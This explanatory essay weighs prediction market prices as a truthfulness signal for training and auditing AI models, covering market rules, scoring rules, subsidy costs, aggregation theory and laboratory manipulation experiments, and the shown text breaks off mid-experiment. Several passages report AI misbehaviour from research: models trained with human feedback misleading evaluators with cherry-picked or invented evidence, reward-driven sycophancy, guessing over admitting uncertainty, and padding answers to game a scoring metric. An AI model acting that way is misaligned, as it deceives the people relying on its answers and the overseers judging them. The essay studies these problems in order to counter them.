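# Prediction markets on claims as a truthfulness signal for AI training

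## How a market prices a claim, and where the price could enter AI training

In a prediction market, people bet on whether a claim will turn out to be true. The market's operator publishes rules for judging the claim, and traders buy and sell an asset that pays out only if the judgment is "true". The asset's price moves as traders act on what they know, so people commonly read it as a probability. Developers of AI language models need a way to tell a model during training which of its answers were good. They often rely on the approval of human raters, who sometimes approve of falsehoods. A market price might be a better guide to truth, either as a reward during training or as a check on what a finished model says.

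### One claim, from rules to payout

Before anyone can bet on the claim that the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026, someone has to write the rules. On Polymarket, a large online exchange, the rules name a source for the answer, an end date and a way to handle edge cases. Polymarket warns traders that these rules, rather than the market's title, settle the bet. Whoever writes the measles rules would have to specify whose count applies, whether to include probable cases as well as confirmed ones, and what happens if the health agency revises its figure the following February.

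Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the official judgment is "true" and nothing otherwise. According to the broker Robinhood's help page *How event contracts work*, a price of $0.70 implies roughly a 70% chance, and the opposite "No" contract would cost about $0.30. The price reflects traders' estimates because they expect to profit by trading when they disagree with it. A trader who puts the chance at 80% expects 80 cents from a contract that costs 70, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 60% buys "No" for 30 cents, expects 40 cents back, and pushes the price down. According to the prediction market FAQ on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a trader with better information keeps buying until the price reaches her own estimate, because she expects to profit on each contract until then.

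This only works if the profit is worth someone's trouble. The same FAQ describes a small site, Futuur, where traders put only a 75% chance on humans failing to reach Mars by 2024. The blogger was nearly certain they would fail, but the market held only about $100, and correcting the error meant tying up that money for a year to earn around $33. He left it alone, and apparently everyone else did too. Futuur lacked liquidity, which is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. Some sites supply a market maker, a program or firm that always offers to buy and sell (often using a formula called a market scoring rule), so that a lone trader has someone to trade with.

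The last step is resolution, the official decision that settles all bets. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands. The first objector must post a matching bond, and the objection starts a new round. A second objection sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. A disputed resolution takes four to six days in all. Kalshi, the other big exchange, names its source agencies in the contract terms, but its own markets team makes the decision, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. If missing data leave the answer undetermined, a rule Kalshi filed with its US regulator lets the exchange divide the money between the two sides as it thinks fair.

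So the price of $0.70 is, strictly, a forecast of how the claim will be decided under the market's written rules. The decision usually matches the truth, but where it might not, traders have a financial incentive to bet on the decision.

### Who trades, and on what

Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. Manifold is a play-money market, where users create most of the questions and bet a currency called mana, which Manifold says nobody can convert to cash. It experimented with cash prizes but dropped them in February 2025, as Ahmed notes in *Manifold Predictions Review*. Metaculus is often listed with these markets, but it explicitly distinguishes itself from them in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Its users state probabilities, and the site scores their forecasts and pools them with a formula that gives more weight to recent ones.

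Prediction markets have large trading volumes but cover a narrow range of subjects. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus estimated that sports account for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. He thought 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges, or about 3.5%, could be useful to anyone besides the bettors. Most claims in a language model's output, such as those about drug interactions, tax law or the causes of the First World War, have no market price, and someone would have to pay to create one.

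### How to tell a good probability from a bad one

Calibration and the Brier score come up often. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% turn out to be true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Here are three invented forecasters on four claims, two of which turned out to be true.

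| Claim | Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.25 |

Ben's squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0375. Carla was right about three of the four claims but does no better than Ana, because her one confident miss has a squared gap of 1. Ana is perfectly calibrated, since exactly half of the claims she put at 50% came true, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which claims to believe. She only repeated the base rate, the share of such claims that are true. Calibration alone doesn't reveal this, and the Brier score does so only by comparison with a better-informed forecaster, because always stating a base rate of *p* earns a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which looks very good whenever *p* is close to 0 or 1.

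### Truthful, honest, and merely approved of

A market price is evidence about whether a claim is true, but not about whether the speaker believes it, and an AI model may state things it doesn't believe. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. The paper prefers standards for truthfulness because checking honesty requires some way of reading a model's beliefs, and because, if only honesty is rewarded, a model that gains from stating a falsehood can satisfy the rule by coming to believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) points out that developers often mistake their truthfulness tests, which mostly measure accuracy, for tests of honesty. A market would have the same limit, since it could show that a model was wrong but not whether it was lying or mistaken.

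In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives it a number (the reward signal), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, the model comes to produce outputs that score highly, whether or not they are what its developers wanted.

In the most familiar version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers the second rates highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects correctness. They trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked paid evaluators to judge the answers under time limits of three and ten minutes. After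 training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current systems, but the direction is harder to dismiss because the training method was ordinary.

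Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for one kind of falsehood, agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For light training, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately

change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward),

where β is the strength of the training and the covariance runs over the answers the model would have given anyway. If agreeing answers tend to earn more, training produces more agreement. To see how often they do, Shapira and colleagues wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing an error, using a language model, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned more on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On the rest, selecting for reward pushed toward correction, so human approval is far from worthless as a signal. But it fails on a large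 minority of cases, and nothing in the reward itself marks out which ones. Commercial systems have had the problem too: in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering, an episode that *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions.

Bad grading can do damage without any flattery. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Under a reward based on the Brier score the same model does best by stating 20%. (Rules with this property, under which a forecaster expects most by reporting what they believe, go by the name of proper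 scoring rules.)

Some claims need neither human approval nor a market because a computer can check them, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof is valid. For the rest, the question is which claims have a market price that is closer to the truth than the signal developers now use.

### What the reward could be

Go back to measles, and suppose a model in training puts the chance at 80%.

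A developer could reward the model for matching the outcome. Under the negative Brier score, a forecast of 80% would earn −0.04 if the claim comes true and −0.64 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't depend on traders' opinions, but the developer has to wait until the end of the year to calculate it. A single outcome is also a very noisy signal, because even when 80% is the right probability, the model receives the larger penalty one time in five.

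The developer could instead reward the model for matching the market price. With the contract at 0.70, the model immediately receives a reward of −0.01. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices this way, as the best available stand-in for a true probability that nobody can observe. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes the trade-off between prices and outcomes, and recommends relying on prices where similar events are rare and on outcomes where they are plentiful. Suppose the true chance is 0.70. A single outcome misses it by an average squared gap of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a price that is persistently ten points off misses by only 0.01. Averaging over *n* similar, independent events reduces the outcome's error to 0.21/*n*, so outcomes match the price's accuracy at about 21 events and are the better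 training signal beyond that. A model trained only on prices will also struggle to become more accurate than the market it copies.

Neither reward is much help with a claim such as "a high minimum wage does not reduce employment", which no scheduled event will settle. For these claims, the reward could be based on a prediction of an evaluator's verdict. The developer names an evaluator, such as a panel of economists with a week to investigate, and opens a market on whether the panel would uphold the claim. The panel judges only a few claims, picked at random, and the price is used in place of its verdict on the others. This method covers many more claims than betting on events does, but it brings back a version of the original problem, because the model is now rewarded for saying what a particular group of people would endorse. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022)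 points out that if graders mark even one answer wrongly, the rule "say what the grader believes" fits their marks better than "say what is true". Paying traders to predict the panel accurately doesn't correct the panel's errors, so the developer has to hope that a careful panel errs much less often than a rater with three minutes.

Predicted verdicts also need careful scoring. Evans and colleagues observe that if evaluators score a model by the share of its claims that are false, the model can improve its score by padding its answers with obvious truths.

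A developer could also use prices to audit a sample of a model's statements instead of using them in training. Evans and colleagues describe certifying a system before its release and adjudicating complaints about particular statements afterwards. They would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, those that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A price suits that standard if the auditor uses the one from the day the model made the statement. If the contract stood at 0.95 and the claim later proved false, the model was probably unlucky, whereas a price of 0.10 would make negligence more likely.

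### Where the idea comes from

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) proposed betting markets on disputed claims, which he called "idea futures". He complained that universities reward researchers for being popular when they should reward them for being right. His best example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. With a market, Wegener could have offered to bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he was right, with a body of geologists to judge the matter in a century. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or put up money to lower it, instead of just ridiculing him. Hanson also imagined a laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, bets on the result before publishing it, and makes $400,000 as the price moves. Such a market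 would reward new discoveries as well as pool what people already know. The journal *Social Epistemology* published a later version of the paper, *Could gambling save science?* (1995).

Hanson's more recent post on Overcoming Bias, *News Error Markets*, comes closest to the predicted verdict. Someone pays to open a market on whether a particular sentence in a news story would be judged wrong by a named type of judging process, if anyone judged it. Readers see the price as a colour, which is pink when the chance of error is above 5%, red above 25% and green below 0.5%. A tax on the bets builds a budget for judging, and when the budget falls short, the market gambles everyone's holdings at the same odds. If the budget is $100 and the judges charge $1,000, there is a one-in-ten chance that all holdings grow tenfold and the judging goes ahead. Otherwise, the bettors lose everything. Traders'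 expected winnings stay the same, but the judges hear only a tenth of such cases. Authors could also post standing offers to sell bets on their own errors cheaply, which Hanson calls "truth bonds".

His figures also show that a market can be well calibrated without identifying which claims are wrong. He estimates that 1 to 2% of news claims are wrong. A market that gave every sentence a 1.5% chance of error would never change the colour of a word, yet it could be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.015.

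Hanson doubts that news readers care enough about accuracy to pay for this, and Truth on the Market's *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* raises the same doubt about markets on settled facts, such as whether the moon landing happened. An AI developer that needs a reward signal, however, would have a direct use for the price and might have the budget to subsidise the market.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues list prediction markets, along with Wikipedia, among the decentralised groups that might evaluate a model's statements, on the ground that markets provide suitable financial incentives. They also propose testing most statements with a less intensive procedure that predicts what a full investigation would conclude, and saving the full investigation for uncertain cases. They don't say that this procedure should be a market, but a market could fill the role. Their most concrete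 suggestion, made in a footnote, is a central, subsidised prediction market that both AI systems and evaluators treat as a trusted source. Evaluators would keep submitting questions relevant to the statements they have to judge, and could reopen old judgments when the market's probabilities changed.

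## When theory says a price should be close to the truth

Economists can tell a developer exactly what it would cost to subsidise a market on a model's claims. Their argument that the resulting price should be accurate depends on conditions, some of which are hard to check.

### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and her pay falls by the size of her error. If she reports *r*, she loses 1 − *r* when the claim is true and *r* when it is false, so her expected pay is −0.7(1 − *r*) − 0.3*r*, or −0.7 + 0.4*r*. This rises with *r*, so she does best by reporting 1, even though she believes 0.7. If she loses the square of her error instead, as under the Brier score, her expected pay is −0.7(1 − *r*)² − 0.3*r*², which is highest when she reports her actual belief, *r* = 0.7. This is why the Brier score is called a proper scoring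 rule and the first rule isn't.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. It pays *b* ln *r* if the claim is true and *b* ln(1 − *r*) if it is false, where *b* sets the stakes. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as the reported probability of the actual outcome approaches zero.

A scoring rule gets one person's opinion, and paying a hundred people separately costs about a hundred times as much and yields a hundred different answers. To avoid this, *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed the market scoring rule, and *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) develops it in detail. The market displays a single probability. Anyone may replace it with their own, in which case they receive the score of the new probability and pay the score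 of the old one. A trader who moves the probability from *p* to *q* therefore earns *b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the claim is true and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. Because each trader pays the score owed to the previous one, the amount the operator pays depends only on the opening and closing probabilities, however many people trade in between.

### What the subsidy buys

Traders usually meet this rule as a market maker selling contracts. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show that the two forms are equivalent. If traders hold *y* "Yes" contracts and *n* "No" contracts, the total they have paid in is tracked by the cost function

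C = *b* ln(exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)),

and each trade costs the difference between C after it and C before it. The price of "Yes" is the rate at which C rises with *y*:

price of Yes = exp(*y*/*b*) / (exp(*y*/*b*) + exp(*n*/*b*)).

In an empty market with *b* = 100 dollars, the price starts at 0.50. To raise it to 0.80, a trader must buy 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, Yes contracts. This raises C from 100 ln 2 = 69.3 to 100 ln 5 = 160.9, so she pays $91.6, an average of 66 cents per contract. If the claim is true, she collects $138.6, for a profit of $47.0, and if it is false, she loses the full $91.6. If she believes the probability is 0.80, her expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about $19.3, and she can't expect to gain more by stopping at any other price.

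If the price opens at 0.50, the operator can lose at most *b* ln 2, which is $69.30 here, or $693,000 for 10,000 claims. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives the operator's loss as *b* times the logarithm of the closing price divided by the opening price, where both prices are for the outcome that occurs. The operator therefore loses money when the price moves toward the eventual outcome and makes money when it moves away. Hanson shows that an operator with some idea of the answers minimises her expected cost by opening at her own estimate. If 5% of a model's claims are false and every market opens at 0.95, the expected cost is at most about $20 a claim, although a single false claim could cost $300.

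A larger *b* makes the market more liquid but also raises the market maker's worst-case loss. With *b* = 100, one contract moves a price near 0.50 by a quarter of a cent. Chen and Pennock consider a broad class of market makers and prove a lower limit on the worst-case loss of any in which one contract never moves the price by more than this. For two outcomes the limit is *b*/2, or $50, so another formula in that class could reduce the $69.3 loss by at most $19.3.

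The example also gives the price of corrupting one label. Imagine that someone wants a false claim to stand at 0.80 when the developer reads the market, perhaps because their own model made the claim. If nobody trades after them, they lose $91.6 at resolution. Other targets cost more or less:

| Price pushed from 0.50 to | Yes contracts | Loss if the claim is false | Gain if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
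| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.3 | $18.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 |
| 0.95 | 294.4 | $230.3 | $64.2 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | $391.2 | $68.3 |

Cost and protection rise together with *b*, so a dollar of maximum subsidy buys a modest amount of protection, about $1.32 against a push to 0.80, and only if the market eventually resolves the claim correctly. The manipulator expects to lose the full $91.6 only on a claim that is certain to be false. On a claim with an even chance of being true, the same push costs 0.5 × 91.6 − 0.5 × 47.0 on average, or about $22. Labels are cheapest to corrupt where the truth is most uncertain, which is also where a developer would most want a market.

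### What a price averages

So far we have considered one trader at a time. When many traders disagree, it isn't obvious what the price measures. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) studies this question in a model without a subsidised market maker. It assumes that traders don't mind risk, have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs, and spend everything on whichever side looks cheap to them. At a price of 0.33, a dollar buys three Yes contracts but only one and a half No contracts. The two sides balance only if twice as many dollars go to No, so two thirds of the traders must think the chance is below 33%. In general, the price π settles where the share of traders with beliefs above π equals π.

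The same price is compatible with very different average beliefs. Manski shows that, at a price of π, the mean belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 0.70, that is between 0.49 and 0.91. The mean is near 0.49 if 30% of traders think the claim is impossible and the rest put its probability barely above 0.70. It is near 0.91 if 70% are certain the claim is true and the rest put its probability just below 0.70. The interval is widest at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and narrows as the price approaches 0 or 1.

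Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that real people rarely bet everything they have on a small edge. They give traders logarithmic utility, a standard description of moderate caution under which an extra dollar matters less the richer one is. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* then buys

*w*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts. Her demand grows in proportion to her disagreement with the price, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when π equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. For other degrees of caution the match is only approximate. With beliefs spread over ten percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find the gap is typically within one point, except in Manski's case of traders indifferent to risk. It grows when beliefs are more dispersed or the price is near 0 or 1.

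Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, independently reaches much the same conclusion. On the usual scale of risk aversion, where logarithmic utility is 1, he finds prices close to the mean belief for values between 0.5 and 1.5, the range of typical estimates. Less cautious traders move the price toward 0.50, and more cautious ones move it further away. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also checked beliefs directly, using a free contest in which about 1,300 players per game stated probabilities for American football results. Market prices on the same games were close to the players' average, though slightly more extreme. This is evidence against Manski's assumptions, at least for football, although the players weren't necessarily the people who set the prices.

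*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that logarithmic utility is the only utility function that makes the price equal the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs. Even logarithmic traders produce a biased price if the outcome also affects their wealth outside the market. Suppose each trader has $100 and will gain $50 elsewhere if a drug is approved, and their average belief is that approval has a 70% chance. They want to bet against approval as insurance, and He and Treich's formula gives a price of about 0.61. Claims about companies, products and laws will often attract traders in this position.

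Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's paper something of a red herring, because the case for these markets had always been that prices forecast well, whatever average of beliefs they represent. That is a fair point, and a record of accurate prices would be enough reason to trust prices on similar claims. But a developer who wants prices on new kinds of claims has to rely partly on theory, and even a price that equals traders' mean belief may be a poor guide to what they jointly know.

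Ottaviani and Sørensen (2009), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs*, show why. Their traders are again risk-neutral with limited budgets, but all see and correctly interpret the same evidence. Suppose opinions about a claim are initially spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the price is 0.50. Evidence then arrives that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A trader who started at 50% should now be at 90%, but in their model the price rises only to 0.75. As Yes contracts become more expensive, the optimists' fixed budgets buy fewer of them, so the market clears only if some of the original doubters switch sides. The trader who sets the new price therefore started out more sceptical than the one who set the old price. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that prices underreact when traders become less cautious as their wealth grows, so the effect doesn't depend on betting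 limits. A model trained to match such prices would learn to respond too weakly to evidence, and the error couldn't be detected from the price alone.

### Whether traders reveal what they know

Traders might also keep information to themselves. Under a market scoring rule, a trader who will trade only once does best by moving the price to her honest estimate, but one who can trade again later might gain by waiting, or by misleading the others and profiting from their mistakes.

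Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, recounts a condition found by Yiling Chen and colleagues that removes the temptation to trade dishonestly. In a logarithmic market on a claim with two possible answers, honest trading at every turn is an equilibrium if the traders' pieces of information are independent once the answer is fixed. Two laboratories that test the same water sample and make unrelated errors would meet this condition. Each result is worth less after the other is public, so both laboratories have reason to trade early. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extend the condition to markets where the answer is never revealed, and describe it as the one under which honest trading is guaranteed in ordinary markets. The condition often fails in practice. Two traders who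 rely on the same flawed news report make the same error, so their information isn't independent given the answer. Chen and colleagues also give an example in which the condition fails and a trader profits by not trading honestly.

Ostrovsky's model lets traders delay and bluff instead of trading honestly at every step, but it gives them unlimited opportunities to trade before the market closes. He proves that in every equilibrium the price approaches the estimate they would reach by pooling everything they know, provided the contract is "separable". Roughly, this means that for any uncertain belief the market could reach, at least one trader may hold information that would change her estimate. If the price stayed wrong, that trader could keep making a profit by trading against it.

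The following contract isn't separable. Two sealed envelopes each contain a red or a black card with equal probability, and the claim is that the colours match. One trader has looked in the first envelope and another has looked in the second. Each still sees a 50% chance of a match, so the price stays at 0.50, even though the two of them together know the answer. This deadlock depends on the even odds. If each card instead has a 60% chance of being red, a trader who saw red puts the chance of a match at 60% and one who saw black puts it at 40%. The first honest trade then reveals that trader's card, and the other trader can work out whether the colours match.

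*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) finds that very few contracts are safe however the information is distributed. The main kind pays one amount in exactly one state of the world and another amount in all the rest, whereas an ordinary claim can turn out true or false in many ways. Letting traders buy extra information cheaply makes most contracts safe in the model, because a small purchase can break a deadlock. But a contract that pays the same in two states and more in two others can still fail at any positive cost of information. The envelope contract is of this type, and so are most yes/no claims once one counts the different ways they could turn out.

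These failures are possible, but the theory gives little idea of how common they are. It does identify one risky kind of claim, in which the relevant facts are spread among specialists and are uninformative on their own. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) add that even separable contracts can fail if some traders have only vague probabilities and dislike the vagueness. How much information the price absorbs then depends on the operator's opening price. Opening at 0.95 would save a developer money but might also influence the result.

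All of these theorems are about the traders' combined knowledge. If every trader has learned the same error from the same textbook, even a perfectly functioning market will price the false claim as almost certainly true. The price also doesn't show what evidence it is based on. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fix this by paying traders for evidence as well as for bets. Its market uses Hanson's logarithmic rule but lowers *b* as good evidence accumulates, so later bets move the price more easily.

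### How a manipulator could improve a price

The $91.6 loss applies when nobody responds to the manipulator. Suppose instead that a better-informed trader, who thinks the claim has a 5% chance of being true, finds the price at 0.80. She can expect to make about $134 by moving it to 0.05, compared with about $49 if the price had still been 0.50. The manipulator's money increases the reward for correcting the price, and might pay for research that wasn't worth doing before.

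Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this effect in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. They start from economist Albert Kyle's model of insider trading, in which market makers see only the total of all orders and can't tell informed traders from people trading for other reasons. They add a manipulator who cares about profit but is also worse off the further the price lands from some target. The other traders know that the manipulator exists but are unsure of the target.

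If traders expect the manipulator to push the price up by some amount, they correct for it, so the expected push has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push acts like random trades by people with no information, so informed traders can expect to win more. This encourages more traders to become informed, or to do more research, which can raise average accuracy.

More noise can improve the price only if the extra profit brings in new traders or new information. Otherwise, noise makes the price worse when traders are short of money or averse to risk. Someone has to be able to discover the truth at a cost the extra profit will cover, and be willing to stake enough money on it. Hanson and Oprea's earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral. An obscure claim from a chatbot's answer, in a market with a $69 subsidy,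 may have no informed traders to attract. Having their money locked up until a distant resolution would discourage them further.

Hanson defends the result in the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, answering a worry that coal and oil interests would distort markets on climate change. He concedes that any particular purchase by a manipulator moves the price if others suspect that the buyer might know something. The improvement in accuracy is an average over everything manipulators might want and everything traders might know, and he says it isn't an absolute guarantee. A developer who trains on thousands of prices might therefore get something like the average benefit, if the conditions hold, but an auditor who relies on one price for one disputed statement could be misled by a single manipulator's trade. Laboratory experiments have since tested the idea.

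### Prices on mathematical claims

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues prove a guarantee for mathematical claims that needs no assumptions about human traders. The traders in their market are computer programs, and the contracts pay out on mathematical statements. Each day, a theorem prover publishes new proofs, the market sets prices on statements, and the traders buy and sell. A statement may go unproved for a long time or forever, so a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the proofs so far haven't ruled out.

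A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit using a program that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the number of days). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices. Their algorithm goes through all possible traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines their trades into those of a single trader. Each day, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because traders' orders must change smoothly with the price.

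The price of every statement then converges. The limit is 1 if the statement is provable, 0 if it is disprovable, and strictly between 0 and 1 if the axioms leave it open. Prices also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a fast program can list one theorem per day, but the proofs are far too long to find in time. The price on day *n* of the theorem listed that day still approaches 1 as *n* grows. If the market kept underpricing these theorems, a simple program that kept buying them would eventually exploit it.

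A training signal uses the price on the day a developer reads it, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about that price. Anyone could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a finite run of bad prices gives traders only a finite gain. A better analysis couldn't supply a general deadline either. Suppose a computer could calculate how long to wait before each price came within a given distance of its limit. It could then search for a proof of a statement while watching for the statement's price to settle below 1. One of the two would always happen, so the computer could decide whether any statement is provable. Gödel, Church and Turing's work in the 1930s shows that this is impossible for any consistent axioms rich enough to include arithmetic.

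## What laboratory markets show about pooling information and resisting manipulation

In a laboratory market, the experimenter can check whether the price has absorbed everything the traders know, because she gave them the information. She can calculate the price a perfect market would reach, compare it with the price a dozen students reach, and run the same market with and without a manipulator. Nobody can check a live market this directly, because nobody has a list of what its traders know.

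### Clues that only work together

The standard design comes from experiments that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published in 1988. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2020) describes them in detail. In one version, twelve traders buy and sell an asset that will pay 50, 240 or 490 "francs". If it is going to pay 50, the experimenters tell half the traders "not 240" and the other half "not 490". No individual knows the value, but any two traders with different clues could work it out by talking. They aren't allowed to talk, so they have to learn from each other's trades.

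If the three values are equally likely, a trader who heard "not 240" values the asset at 270, the average of 50 and 490. One who heard "not 490" values it at 145. Anyone who had heard "not 50" would pay up to 365. A careful trader might notice that nobody is buying between 270 and 365, infer that nobody heard "not 50", and conclude that the asset must be worth 50. If everyone reasons this way, the price falls to 50. But if traders rely only on their own clues, it settles around 270, because those who heard "not 240" keep buying below that price.

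Plott and Sunder ran eleven sessions and found that prices failed to reveal the value of a single asset that paid different amounts to different traders. They reported that prices did reveal the value when the asset paid every trader the same amount, or when traders could trade a separate contract for each possible state. They said only that markets *can* pool information in this way, but Corgnet and colleagues complain that later papers often cite them as showing that markets actually pool it.

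Corgnet and colleagues repeated both of the successful designs in a preregistered replication with 144 students and four times as much data. Overall, prices matched the true value no better than they matched the predictions for traders who learn nothing from each other. By average distance, prices were significantly further from the true value than from those predictions. Corgnet and colleagues calculate that someone who was 90% confident that these markets pool information should have been 99% confident after the original experiment and less than 2% confident after the replication. The calculation assumes that any real effect is as large as the original one, so it is stronger evidence against strong pooling than against weak pooling.

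They then tried both simplifications at once, in eight sessions with new students, and this time prices did move toward the correct price. Averaged over the sessions, trades late in the experiment were about 48 francs from the correct price and 127 francs from the price that traders would set if they learned nothing from each other. Results varied a lot, with an error of less than a franc in one session and 108 francs in another.

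It makes sense that the combination helps. A student who knows that the value isn't 240 knows that the "240" contract is worthless and will sell it at any price, so the others can infer her clue almost directly from her sales. With a single asset, the same clue only makes her willing to trade at 270, which is much harder to interpret.

An ordinary yes/no contract has both features, since "Yes" pays everyone the same amount and traders can bet on either answer. The result is encouraging for a market on a model's claims, unless some traders also stand to gain or lose money elsewhere depending on the answer, because the contract is then worth different amounts to different people. Corgnet and colleagues want an independent replication before anyone relies on the new design. The published version of their paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), concludes that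 pooling is "fragile".

Experience may help traders pool information, but the evidence conflicts. According to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), Forsythe and Lundholm found in 1990 that pooling is more likely when traders have repeated experience and all know how the asset pays. Corgnet and colleagues found no improvement in the sessions of their replication where every trader was experienced.

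Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, used data from 664 experimental markets in five studies to estimate how much of traders' information ends up in prices. Prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. So a price should be more accurate for a claim that anyone can check against published evidence than for one that depends on facts scattered among specialists. Limited reasoning may partly explain why prices miss so much private information. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, notes that most human subjects reason no more than two steps about what others know.

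### Paying traders to push the price up

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) added manipulators to a version of the Plott and Sunder design. They recruited 96 students, who traded a single asset in eight sessions of twelve. The asset paid 0, 40 or 100. In the manipulation sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus for a high median price, so they had a reason to push the price up whatever the asset was worth.

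The manipulators bid higher. The other traders knew the direction of the bias and became willing to accept lower prices, which offset the high bids. Price accuracy did not differ significantly between sessions with and without manipulators.

But prices weren't accurate to begin with. When the asset was worth 100 instead of 0, its price was only about 20 higher, a slope of about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. Traders who learned nothing from each other would produce roughly the same slope. If the three values are equally likely and the price settles at the highest private estimate, the price will be 50 when the asset is worth 0 and 70 when it is worth 40 or 100, which gives a slope of about 0.18. The manipulators therefore had very little accuracy to destroy, and eight sessions are too few to rule out a modest effect. Researchers also disagree about how to read the sessions without manipulators.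 Deck, Lin and Porter count them as confirming Plott and Sunder, whereas Corgnet and colleagues list the paper among those that found substantial mispricing.

### Manipulators who succeeded

Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, used a robot as the manipulator. Over 36 sessions, 432 students traded in groups of twelve an asset worth 125, 375 or 525. In half the sessions the robot, which knew nothing about the value, bought ten shares early in each five-minute period and sold them later. The students knew that an uninformed robot was trading, but not its strategy.

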